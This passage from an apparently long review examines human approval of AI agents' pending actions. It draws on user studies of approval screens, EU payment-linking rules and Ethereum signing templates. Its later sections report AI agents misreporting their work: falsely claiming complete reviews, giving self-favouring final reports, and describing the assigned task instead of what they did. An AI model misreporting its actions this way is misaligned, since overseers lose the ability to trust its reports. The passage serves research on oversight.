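
In the paper's example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent then asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`, which contains individual invoice rows. A short description of this request can be entirely true, since the file name is right and the auditor is an approved recipient, but the reviewer also needs to know what the file contains and what the user ruled out. The third interface includes both facts in its log, but the reviewer has to find and connect them. The fourth connects them in a statement just above the buttons, with links to the logged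 events that support it. The reviewer still has to judge whether the request is a violation, because the statement doesn't label it as one.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
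| With restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 points between the first interface and the last, with 22.5 points coming from adding facts and the rest from rearranging them. This is probably the best available evidence of how much harm an omission can do on an approval screen. Approvals of safe requests fell by only 6 points, so people weren't simply refusing more of everything.

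The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The intervals for comprehension and safe approvals also include zero. The time saving of about 5 seconds per decision was clearer, though its interval excludes zero by only a tenth of a second. The rearranged display didn't help when the unsafe effect depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each layout.

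The paper gives intervals only for this last comparison. If the others are about as uncertain, roughly 12 points either way, the gains from adding the arguments (11.7 points) and from adding the restriction and log (10.8 points) could each also be due to chance, though the total drop of 31 points almost certainly isn't.

Hossain and colleagues also report that people's confidence was better calibrated with the fourth interface, where the Brier score was 0.143, compared with 0.210 with the short description. This score averages the squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, so lower is better, but it also falls when people are right more often. If everyone had given their group's average accuracy as their confidence, the score would have fallen almost as much, from 0.217 to 0.155. People probably had little sense of which of their own decisions were wrong, whichever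 interface they used.

The study has other limits. Each interface had only 20 participants, all unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. The researchers didn't publish an analysis plan before collecting the data. Half of the requests were unsafe, which would be very unusual in real use.

If instead 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the fourth interface would cut the number of unsafe actions approved from about 5.5 to 2.4. It would also add about 58 refusals of safe actions and nearly five hours of reading. That could be a good trade for bank transfers but a bad one for calendar entries. In practice, the result would probably be worse, because people who rarely see unsafe requests tend to stop looking for them.

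### Accurate descriptions that people approve anyway

People may decide carelessly even when the description they are given is accurate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, each with a plain-language description that included the data, recipient or amount involved. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had assigned. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

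One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the tasks, or 40.3%. Thirty of the 34 people allowed one of these, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the rate is 32%.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted every action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, even if the participant welcomed it, and some people may have wanted the $25 lounge pass. Other approvals are harder to explain as something the participant wanted. Twelve of the 34 people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

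People in this group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. That is half the median time that Hossain and colleagues recorded for a short description, and it leaves little time to compare a request with the original task. In another group, a model approved eight routine actions, so participants decided on only ten. They still approved 46.1% of the requests that went beyond the tasks.

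A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of these rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests the agent brought them. This group is harder to compare with the others because Yan recruited extra people for it later and its members saw only the requests that their rules hadn't settled. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

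For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents at work and surveyed another 115. Participants said that how closely they looked depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. The researchers warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

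### Which details people check

Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 users of cryptocurrency wallets about what they look at before signing a request. Respondents most often said they looked at the amount (78%) and the recipient's address (71%). Few said they examined the fee, the network or the expiry date. Most respondents (64%) mainly trusted familiar wallets and brands, while 32% relied on contract data that they could verify.

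These are self-reports, and people may be less careful in practice. In a follow-up, 30 people decided which simulated requests to sign. They chose to sign a phishing request 40% of the time and an ordinary permission to spend a limited amount 43% of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

If people behave similarly with bank payments, a reviewer would be more likely to notice a wrong amount than a missing condition. Reviewers would probably question a description of the payment to Corvin Studios that gave €24,500 instead of €2,450. They might not notice that a description left out the cancellation rule for disputed invoices, because it would still include everything that most people check.

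Qin and Duan then built a display that uses templates to decode a signing request into plain language, such as "You are granting Uniswap permission to spend up to 100 USDC on your behalf." They compared it with an ordinary wallet screen, which shows the technical fields or raw code. Each participant used one of the two and decided whether to sign six requests. The table gives the share who signed.

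| Request | Risk | Ordinary screen | Decoded screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote on a proposal | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Transfer tokens through another contract | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Give unlimited permission to spend a token | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

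With the decoded screen, people signed more of the harmless requests and fewer of the dangerous ones. Qin and Duan report average accuracy of 84.2%, compared with 67.9% for the ordinary screen. They report a sample of 128 people, 64 per screen, but the percentages in the table fit groups of 52 and 51, and the total in one published test is 103. The average accuracies don't follow from the table either. For the four requests with a clear right answer, the table's percentages imply averages of 87.7% for the decoded screen and 62.5% for the ordinary one. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

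It's also unclear how much of the effect came from the wording. The decoded screen marked each request as low, medium or high risk, with a green, yellow or red label near the signing button. In the paper's analysis of participants' comments, 48 people mentioned the risk labels and 12 mentioned the plain-language summaries. Someone who sees a red label can refuse the request without reading the description. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by never displaying a verdict.

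One participant said of the decoded screen, "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation". Qin and Duan didn't test this. All the explanations in their experiment appear to have been correct, and people who used them became more willing to rely on the system in the future.

### Faster checks and greater confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident without helping them find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that asks for approval before irreversible actions. In the last one, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's answers to research questions were correct. Although the answers were already finished, judging them is similar to approving a pending action because the reader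 has to decide whether to trust the agent's account of its work.

For half of the questions, participants saw the usual record of the agent's work, a long list of steps with screenshots. For the other half, they also saw a checklist of what a correct answer required, which marked each item as met, not met or unresolved. A list below the checklist showed the assumptions the agent had made, such as which price applied. Each item linked to the relevant step or screenshot.

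When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference of only two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers.

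Confidence changed more. When people accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. These results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saving includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that wrong green ticks on the checklists contributed to the misplaced confidence. They wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. An agent's description of its own action could mislead people in the same way.

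In the first of the three studies, also with 12 people, one participant had the agent put a pizza, garlic puffs and fries into an online shopping cart. The participant read in the agent's log that three items had been added and believed it, but the cart contained only two. In another task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. For six people, it couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Three of them noticed.

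In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the agent's steps seemed to encourage this. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart and 65% with an early version of the checklist, although the two displays came with different questions. Explaining the agent's reasons for a pending action might have the same effect as the flowchart, because the reasons can be sensible even when the recipient is wrong.

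### Checks that couldn't have found the fault

Careful people can also check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers had planted a fault that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before submitting their work.

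Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests. But their checks produced evidence that could have exposed the fault in only 35 cases, and in five of those they saw the evidence without recognizing what it meant. One task, for example, was to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

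A reviewer who only checks whether each sentence of a description is true can fail in the same way, because every sentence can be true even when the description omits a recipient.

People who fixed the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slowing down would have helped the others. Skill seems to have mattered, since beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

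Feedback may help too. Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three tasks, and the share of faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, though no more frequent. Practice could explain part of this improvement.

A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more alert. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after one where the tests had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds, a reviewer who catches one bad description will be careful with the next one but return to normal soon afterwards.

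The 39% shouldn't be used as a general detection rate. The researchers chose the faults, and the share that people fixed ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another. The faults were also in the code, not in a description of it. The study does suggest that showing reviewers the full record next to a description won't be enough if they don't know what to look for in the record.

### Honest descriptions with natural errors

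No study has yet tested how often people notice the errors that models make on their own when they honestly describe a pending action. A person believed one such error in the online shopping cart example, but one case can't show how often this happens. Traders in the *TxSum* experiments probably read some wrong explanations of Ethereum transactions, but the published results don't separate decisions based on those from decisions based on correct ones.

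Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that 15 language models acting as reviewers refused 30% of actions that didn't match the agent's description when shown that description, and 98% when shown the actual call.

Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. Such a study would be useful, but errors that researchers invent may be easier or harder to notice than those models make.

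Natural errors are hard to study because they are rare. Hossain and colleagues had 120 unsafe requests for each interface, and their main comparison was still uncertain by about 12 points in each direction. If 2% of descriptions contained an error, reviewers would have to read 6,000 to see 120 faulty ones. At 12 descriptions per person, that would take 500 people for each interface.

In a cheaper design, models would first describe several thousand real action records, and experts would find the faulty descriptions. Reviewers would then see a selection with many more errors than usual, half with the record alongside and half without. Researchers could then measure whether people catch a wrong amount more often than a missing condition, and how much the record helps. The detection rates would probably be too high, because people who often see errors stay more alert than someone approving their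 fortieth correct payment of the week.

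## Payment rules and wallet standards on what must be shown

A model that describes a payment has to write out the amount and may get it wrong. Ordinary code can copy the amount from the action record instead. EU law requires banks to show payers two exact values, and cryptocurrency developers have written standards for displaying many more.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

When a customer in the EU pays online, the bank usually has to apply *strong customer authentication*, which means checking two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For these payments, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) also requires *dynamic linking*, which ties the customer's approval to the details of one payment. Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets four requirements:

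1. The payer knows the amount and the payee.
2. The approval code is specific to that amount and payee.
3. The code that the bank accepts matches the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering.

The article leaves the method to the bank. Typically, the bank's app displays "€2,450.00 to Corvin Studios", Dana confirms with a fingerprint, and the app calculates a code from the amount, the payee and a secret key. If malware then changes the payee, the code no longer matches and the bank refuses the payment.

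The rule applies to banks and other payment providers, not to developers of agents. If an agent's description gave Dana the wrong amount, the bank's screen would still have to show the right one, so Dana would have a second chance to notice the error. But the rule covers only two of the payment's five required fields. A bank could follow it without showing the date or the dispute condition, and it may not know about the condition if the agent's software handles it.

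The rule is looser for batches, where the code has to be specific only to the total and the payees. Suppose Dana approves €500 for one supplier and €1,500 for another. Swapping the two amounts afterward would leave the total and the payees the same, so the article wouldn't require the code to fail.

The latest consolidated version of the regulation dates from September 2023. The main amendment so far, from 2022, changed the rules on logging in to view an account, not those on dynamic linking. A new Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, but most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029. The 2018 regulation should therefore remain in force for about two more years.

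A payment can go to the wrong person even when the payee's name is correct. Under the agreed text of the new regulation, published by the Council of the EU (2026), a bank is considered to have paid the right payee if it followed the account number, whatever name the payer entered. If the record pairs Corvin Studios' name with a thief's account, the thief gets the money. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer to check the payee's name on euro transfers. The new regulation will extend such checks to other credit transfers, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026).

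### Signing named fields

Ethereum wallets used to ask people to sign messages that appeared as a long string of letters and digits. Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, define a standard for messages made of named fields, each with a type such as an address, a whole number or text. Their example is a short piece of mail:

```
from:      Cow   0xCD2a...D826
to:        Bob   0xbBbB...bBbB
contents:  Hello, Bob!
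```

The wallet produces the signature in three steps:

1. It calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint, from the names, types and values of the fields.
2. It combines this with a *domain separator*, a fingerprint of the application's details, such as its name and the address of the contract that will check the signature.
3. It signs the combined fingerprint with the user's secret key.

Changing one character of the greeting changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. The signature covers every field in the message, while dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee. The domain separator prevents a signature meant for one application from working in another.

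The standard doesn't prevent *replay*, in which someone submits the same signed message twice, so the application has to reject the second copy. An approval screen for agents needs the same protection, or one click could release the payment to Corvin Studios twice.

Agent developers could borrow this method. Their software would fingerprint the action record when displaying it, and run the action only if the fingerprint still matched. Anthropic's approval guide includes a sample that moves an approved command to another folder. With this check, the altered command would need a new approval.

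Named fields let wallets display these messages in a readable form, but according to Qin and Duan, wallets typically show them as raw data, with technical parameters that overwhelm users.

### Templates for wallet screens

*Clear signing* means showing people in readable form what their signature will authorize. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a format for display templates. The specification is still officially a draft, but some wallets already use it. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced the launch of clear signing in May 2026 as an open standard backed by wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation.

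Anyone can contribute a template. Castillo and colleagues expect the developers of each application to write its templates, because they know what its functions do. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* walks through the template for Tether, the company behind the dollar-linked token USDT. Suppose the record contains this call:

```
function:  transfer
_to:       0xd8dA...6045
_value:    1000000
```

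The template labels this function "Send", marks `_value` as an amount of tokens and marks `_to` as an address that may have a name. USDT has six decimal places, so the wallet divides the value by a million:

```
Send
Amount   1 USDT
To       vitalik.eth
```

According to the documentation of Monad, a blockchain that runs Ethereum-style programs, the wallet looks up the template by network and contract address, checks that it belongs to that contract, decodes the values and formats them. No language model is involved, so unit conversion, a likely source of error when a model writes the text, is a fixed calculation.

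A template can also contain a sentence with gaps, such as "Send {value} to {to}". The completed sentence reads like a model's description, but code fills in the values. If any gap can't be filled correctly, the wallet must drop the sentence and show the separate fields.

Even these sentences can omit important information. One of the specification's examples, for a request to spend several tokens, reads "Approve {spender} to spend multiple tokens until {sigDeadline}". The amounts are in separate fields, and the specification allows a wallet to display the sentence without them. It recommends showing the fields too or making them easy to open.

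### Missing and faulty templates

Under the specification, a wallet that finds no matching template should display a safe fallback, such as "Unknown function" with the raw arguments, which leaves the user to read data meant for machines. The wallet must not apply an unrelated template.

This must still happen often. Bankless reported around the launch that more than 40 protocols had published templates, while Sourcify had a dataset of over 28 million contracts with published code. One protocol can have many contracts, and many contracts are rarely used, so the gap is less serious than those numbers suggest. But coverage depends on developers volunteering to write templates.

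A template can also contain an error, which then affects everyone who uses it. Two of the specification's own examples have errors. One template describes an "airdrop", which sends tokens to a list of people, but its fields display only the first recipient and the first of three values. This is the same omission as leaving Tom Reyes out of Dana's email, repeated for every transaction that uses the template. The other example displays 1,000,000 units of the token DAI as "1 DAI", which assumes that DAI has six decimal places. It has 18, so a wallet using that setting would overstate the amount a trillionfold.

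Attackers can also write templates. *Implement ERC-7730*, a guide for developers, warns that the public registry can contain malicious entries "by design", because it is open to everyone. Auditors can sign statements that a template matches its contract, and each wallet chooses which auditors to trust. In *EIP-7730*, the standard's discussion thread, one participant argued that wallets should distinguish a template with no valid statement from one that someone removed as malicious. Otherwise, users would see the same fallback for a known scam as for a harmless contract that nobody has described.

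An accurate template can also mislead if the data inserted into it is deceptive. The creator of a worthless token can name it "USDT". Castillo and colleagues also describe a token whose name contains the words "to vitalik.eth", so that the filled-in sentence reads "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth to 0x123…". An email sender's software has a similar problem with contact names, since anyone can call themselves Maria Lund, so it should display the full address next to the name.

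### Templates for the payment and the email

For the payment to Corvin Studios, the tool's developer would write one template, and code would fill it from the action record. A model could add an explanation below, under a label showing where it came from:

```
FROM THE PAYMENT RECORD
Payee       Corvin Studios
Account     ending 4471
Amount      €2,450.00
Date        15 March 2027
Cancel if   invoice 881 has status "disputed"

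EXPLANATION WRITTEN BY AI (MAY BE WRONG)
Pays the studio's latest invoice.
```

If most payments have no condition, the developer may want to hide the condition line when it's empty. ERC-7730 has a rule that hides a field only when its value is on a specified list. Always hiding the field would be dangerous, because the template would leave out every condition.

The email's template would print the recipients, subject and attachment, followed by the body in full:

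```
FROM THE EMAIL RECORD
To           maria.lund@norvik.example
Copy to      tom.reyes@brightwell.example
Subject      Revised quote
Attachment   quote_v3.pdf
Body         Hi Maria, here is the revised quote. ...
```

This table shows what happens to the errors from the earlier examples, along with some that a template can't prevent:

| Error | With a correct template |
|---|---|
| The amount appears as €2,540.00 | Ruled out, because code copies the value |
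| Tom Reyes appears to work at Norvik | Ruled out, because code copies the address |
| The copied recipient or the dispute condition is missing | Ruled out, because the template includes the field |
| "As Maria asked" has no support in the record | Still possible, but only in the labeled explanation |
| The record contains the wrong account number | Remains, because code copies the wrong number |
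| The agent attached an old version of the quote | Remains, because the file name may look right |
| Dana misses a promise in the last line of the body | Remains, unless Dana reads the whole body |

The explanation could also include an invented claim that the bank can reverse the payment within 24 hours. Under the new Payment Services Regulation, a payer generally can't revoke an order after the bank has received it, although the payer can stop a payment scheduled for a later day until the end of the previous business day. A reader who believed the claim might approve the payment with less care.

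A correct value may also mean nothing to the reader. Dana probably doesn't know whether Corvin Studios' account ends in 4471. Ordinary code could compare the account number with those in earlier payments and print "same account as the last six payments" or "first payment to this account". These statements are as exact as the fields if the payment history is right.

The body of an email is harder because it is a single field of free text. In the mail example from EIP-712, the signature protects every character of `contents`, but the standard doesn't mark which sentence matters. Printing the body in full avoids errors but leaves all the reading to Dana. Cutting it after three lines would hide the promise to refund Maria's deposit. As a compromise, a model could pick out the sentences that contain commitments, and code could copy them word for word. The model could still miss one, but it couldn't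 change its wording.

### Why a code diff resists a template

An ERC-7730 template works because a developer knows in advance what each field of a function means. For example, the second value in a USDT transfer is always the amount. A diff has fields too, such as the file name, the line number and whether a line was added or removed, but the important part is the text of the lines. Nobody can write a template in advance to explain what a deleted line did, because the line could be blank or it could be the check that stops strangers from issuing refunds.

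A more powerful template language wouldn't solve this. Sourcify explains that ERC-7730 deliberately excludes general programming so that wallets can stay small and isolated. A code review tool could drop that limit, but no program can work out in every case what another program will do.

Code can still print many facts about a diff exactly. If the refund function were in a file called `refunds.py`, the screen could show this:

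```
Files changed         refunds.py
Lines removed         4
Lines added           1
Test files changed    none
Removed lines containing "if" or "raise":
    if not user.can_refund(order):
        raise PermissionError
```

A simple text search finds the last two lines, and they would alert most reviewers to the missing permission check. The search would also give false alarms, because moved code appears in a diff as one deletion and one addition. And it's easy to weaken a check without deleting it, for example by changing "and" to "or" in a condition. Similarly, the line about tests can show that an agent edited a test, but not whether the edit made the test easier to pass.

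### What model-written text adds

Showing exact fields helps only if people can understand them. In Qin and Duan's survey, users found function names harder to understand than spending limits or expiry dates, and many described names such as `swapExactTokens` as opaque or meant for developers. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved many unsafe requests even with the exact arguments on screen.

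Templates also become less useful as actions get more complicated. When a request contains several operations, ERC-7730 suggests joining their descriptions with "and", so that one sentence covers both a permission to spend 1,000 USDC and the swap that uses it. This works for two steps, but a dozen would leave the reader with a long list of accurate statements and little idea of the overall result. In the *TxSum* experiments, model-written explanations helped people understand complex Ethereum transactions much better, even though some of the details were probably wrong.

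A model can also describe an action that nobody has written a template for. In the *TxSum* dataset, 20.2% of the contracts had no verified list of their functions and inputs, so a wallet could not reliably decode calls to them. For these contracts, the explanation system works from visible effects such as token transfers, uses cautious phrases such as "swap-like routing" and adds a warning.

People may read only the explanation if it appears next to the exact fields, because it's easier. Placing it below the fields and requiring it to omit amounts and recipients would at least make readers look at the record for those.

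Models could also draft templates. A developer would check each draft once, with test values such as an empty condition or a very large amount, and code would then use the template for every later action of that kind. A mistake the developer missed would affect all of those actions, but checking one template carefully is much more practical than checking thousands of descriptions.

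## Estimating the risk that a pending action is misdescribed

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for one- or two-sentence descriptions of pending actions. Developers who need one can adjust a rate from longer summaries or measure the rate directly on their own descriptions. Adjusting takes minutes, but the estimate can easily be too low by a factor of two or three.

### From a summary rate to a description rate

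Suppose a benchmark finds an error in 10% of its summaries, and each summary makes eight claims. If every claim has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, then:

- (1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.90, so *p* = 1.3%.
- A description with two claims contains an error 1 − 0.987² = 2.6% of the time.

Errors may not be independent, though. If every faulty summary had exactly one wrong claim, two of its claims picked at random would include the wrong one a quarter of the time, which gives a rate of 2.5%. If every claim in a faulty summary were wrong, the rate would be 10%. The same published figure is therefore compatible with any rate from 2.5% to 10%.

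Errors seem to cluster. Of the 162 work reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim, 100 had two or more. The reports averaged about 5.8 claims. If errors were independent, the share of reports with an error would imply that 7.8% of claims were wrong, but about 20.5% were, or 2.6 times as many. Some of the gap may come from differences in length between reports, but the independence formula would mislead a developer either way. Using the 7.8% rate, it predicts errors in 15% of two-claim reports, which is lower than the actual error rate for a single claim.

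Starting from a rate per claim avoids this problem. In the 28-model study of conversations, 3.6% of the facts in GPT-5's summaries lacked support. At that rate, a description with two claims would contain at least one unsupported claim between 3.6% and 7.2% of the time, depending on how often the two errors occur together.

Both methods also assume that the claims in a short text are as easy to get right as those in a long one, which is doubtful. A long summary includes many general statements, such as "they discussed the budget", which are hard to get wrong, but a description of a payment consists almost entirely of names, amounts and dates.

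### Omissions in a shorter text

A shorter description has fewer chances to contain a false statement but also less room for required fields. The payment to Corvin Studios has five required fields. If a model omits each one 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of its descriptions are incomplete. If the omissions are not independent, the share could range from 5%, if the model always omits all five together, to 25%, if it never omits more than one.

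The average miss rate doesn't show which field the model misses. Suppose the model misses the dispute condition 20% of the time and each of the other fields only 1% of the time. The average is 4.8%, and 23.2% of descriptions are incomplete, almost the same as before, but most of the incomplete descriptions now present a conditional payment as certain.

If a strict length limit leaves room for only two of the five fields, the description will always be incomplete, regardless of these rates. The open-source coding agent that requests descriptions of five to ten words would have this problem with any payment like this one.

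### How pending actions differ from benchmark texts

| Difference | Effect on false statements | Effect on omissions |
|---|---|---|
| The source is short and has labeled fields | Probably fewer, because the model can copy values | Probably fewer, but far from none |
| The same fields are required every time | Little effect | Fewer, if the developer gives the model the list |
| The description is only a sentence or two | Fewer per description | More |
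| The model that acts also writes the description | Probably more | Probably more |

A short source doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the 28-model study, models usually summarized short everyday chats less faithfully than long meetings. Customer service conversations averaged 266 tokens, almost as short as the chats, but Zhou and colleagues found support for 95.8% of the facts in GPT-5's summaries of them, compared with 93.1% for the chats. The kind of text evidently mattered more than its length. An action record should be easier to summarize accurately than any of these because every value is labeled.

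Labels may do less to prevent omissions. *EMSDialog* (2026) describes a system that turns ambulance crews' patient records into practice conversations. The researchers gave a model the correct list of medical concepts from each record, had it plan a conversation, and checked the plan by hand. Of the concepts in the plans, 98.4% came from the record, but the plans left out 28.3% of the record's concepts even though the model had the correct list. The model may have dropped some because they didn't suit a conversation, so the omission rate is probably lower when a model describes a pending action.

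Requiring fixed fields helps with this. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models read a text and filled in a form with set fields. The best model filled in 99.6% of the fields and the worst 85.3%, but among models that nearly always followed the form's structure, 17–31% of the values were wrong. Those models had to find the values in ordinary text, whereas a model describing a payment is given them directly, so its error rate should be much lower. The result is still a good reason to score missing fields and wrong values separately.

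A one-sentence description has less room for false statements, and it may also end before one mistake leads to others. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that models' wrong answers to questions tend to be longer than their right ones, partly because an early mistake often leads to more.

### When the author is also the actor

An agent often describes its own action, whereas a model tested on a benchmark summarizes text that someone else wrote. One misunderstanding could therefore affect both the agent's action and its description.

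Suppose Dana tells the agent to request $30 from Tom Reyes, and it prepares a transfer of $30 to Tom instead. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses almost the same mistake as an example of choosing the wrong tool. Here are three possible descriptions:

| Description | Does it match the record? | Dana's likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Sends Tom Reyes $30. | Yes | Refuse |
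| Requests $30 from Tom Reyes. | No | Approve |
| Settles the $30 with Tom Reyes. | Too vague to say | Approve |

The risk depends heavily on how often wrong actions are also misdescribed. If 2% of actions and 2.6% of descriptions are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, about one action in 1,900 will be both wrong and misdescribed. If every wrong action is misdescribed, the figure rises to one in 50.

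A model that misreads the task can still describe its action accurately. If the model thought Dana wanted to send money, it would probably write "Sends Tom Reyes $30", and Dana could catch the mistake. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) calls this *wrong-goal execution*, in which the agent takes a coherent series of valid steps toward something the user didn't ask for. The description hides the error when the model understood Dana but picked the wrong tool, or when it repeated Dana's words without checking its own tool call.

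Coding agents sometimes describe the task they were given instead of what they did. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted a card on the screen to show the reason for an error. The agent edited the wrong part of the program, a list on the settings page, but reported that the reason would appear in the card. This kind of mistake made up only 3.8% of the claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, though users may well have missed other such mistakes.

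Larger tests also suggest that poor work and misleading reports go together. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. The material was short enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, it falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

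Claude Opus 5 always mentioned the gap, but it also falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made that false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but it failed to mention the gap in 66%. A test that counted only false statements would have rated Grok-4.6 as far more honest than Claude Opus 5.

Smyth and colleagues also found that agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Some of this difference follows from the study's design, because only agents that skipped files could count as misleading, and agents that skip files will naturally miss more defects. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that wrong work and wrong reports occur together. Comparing the misleading agents with agents that admitted skipping files would be more informative.

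*AgentSWE* (2026), which had models build software agents, found that the errors in the models' final reports all favored the model. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

One possible cause is that models are worse at noticing errors in text they have just written. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's. Making the model continue with a word that signals a correction removed most of this gap, so the models were able to correct these errors but didn't do so unprompted.

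If that were the main cause, a model with no memory of the work should be a much better checker. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Reviews in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the session that had produced the work, but the difference could be due to chance. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds that the reviewer in the new session also couldn't see the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. And because the errors were planted, the results may not apply when a model has to question its own misunderstanding.

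Most of this evidence comes from reports on long, finished jobs. A description of a single pending action should be easier to get right, because the model writes it next to the arguments and doesn't have to recall earlier steps. A plan submitted for approval is more like a long job. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then checked whether they carried out the steps in order. The models did so in 12–68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. The range was 33–92% for the shortest plans and 0–33% for plans of more than ten steps. Some of these departures were probably sensible responses to what the agent found along the way, but they still differed from what the user had approved.

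Wrong actions and wrong descriptions very probably occur together more often than chance would predict. None of these studies shows how much more often this happens for single pending actions, so an estimate should cover a wide range.

### Tool calls that succeed and tasks that fail

The risk also depends on how many pending actions are wrong. Developers can't learn this from error logs, because a transfer to the wrong person doesn't cause an error.

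*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 office tasks in a simulated mailbox with a calendar, contacts and to-do lists. The best configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, even though 99.7% of its 1,170 tool calls ran without an error.

| Kind of task | Passed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Organizing folders | 8 of 9 |
| Setting up mail filters | 8 of 10 |
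| Writing and changing messages | 11 of 15 |
| Tasks with several coordinated steps | 3 of 17 |
| Creating and changing calendar events | 2 of 12 |

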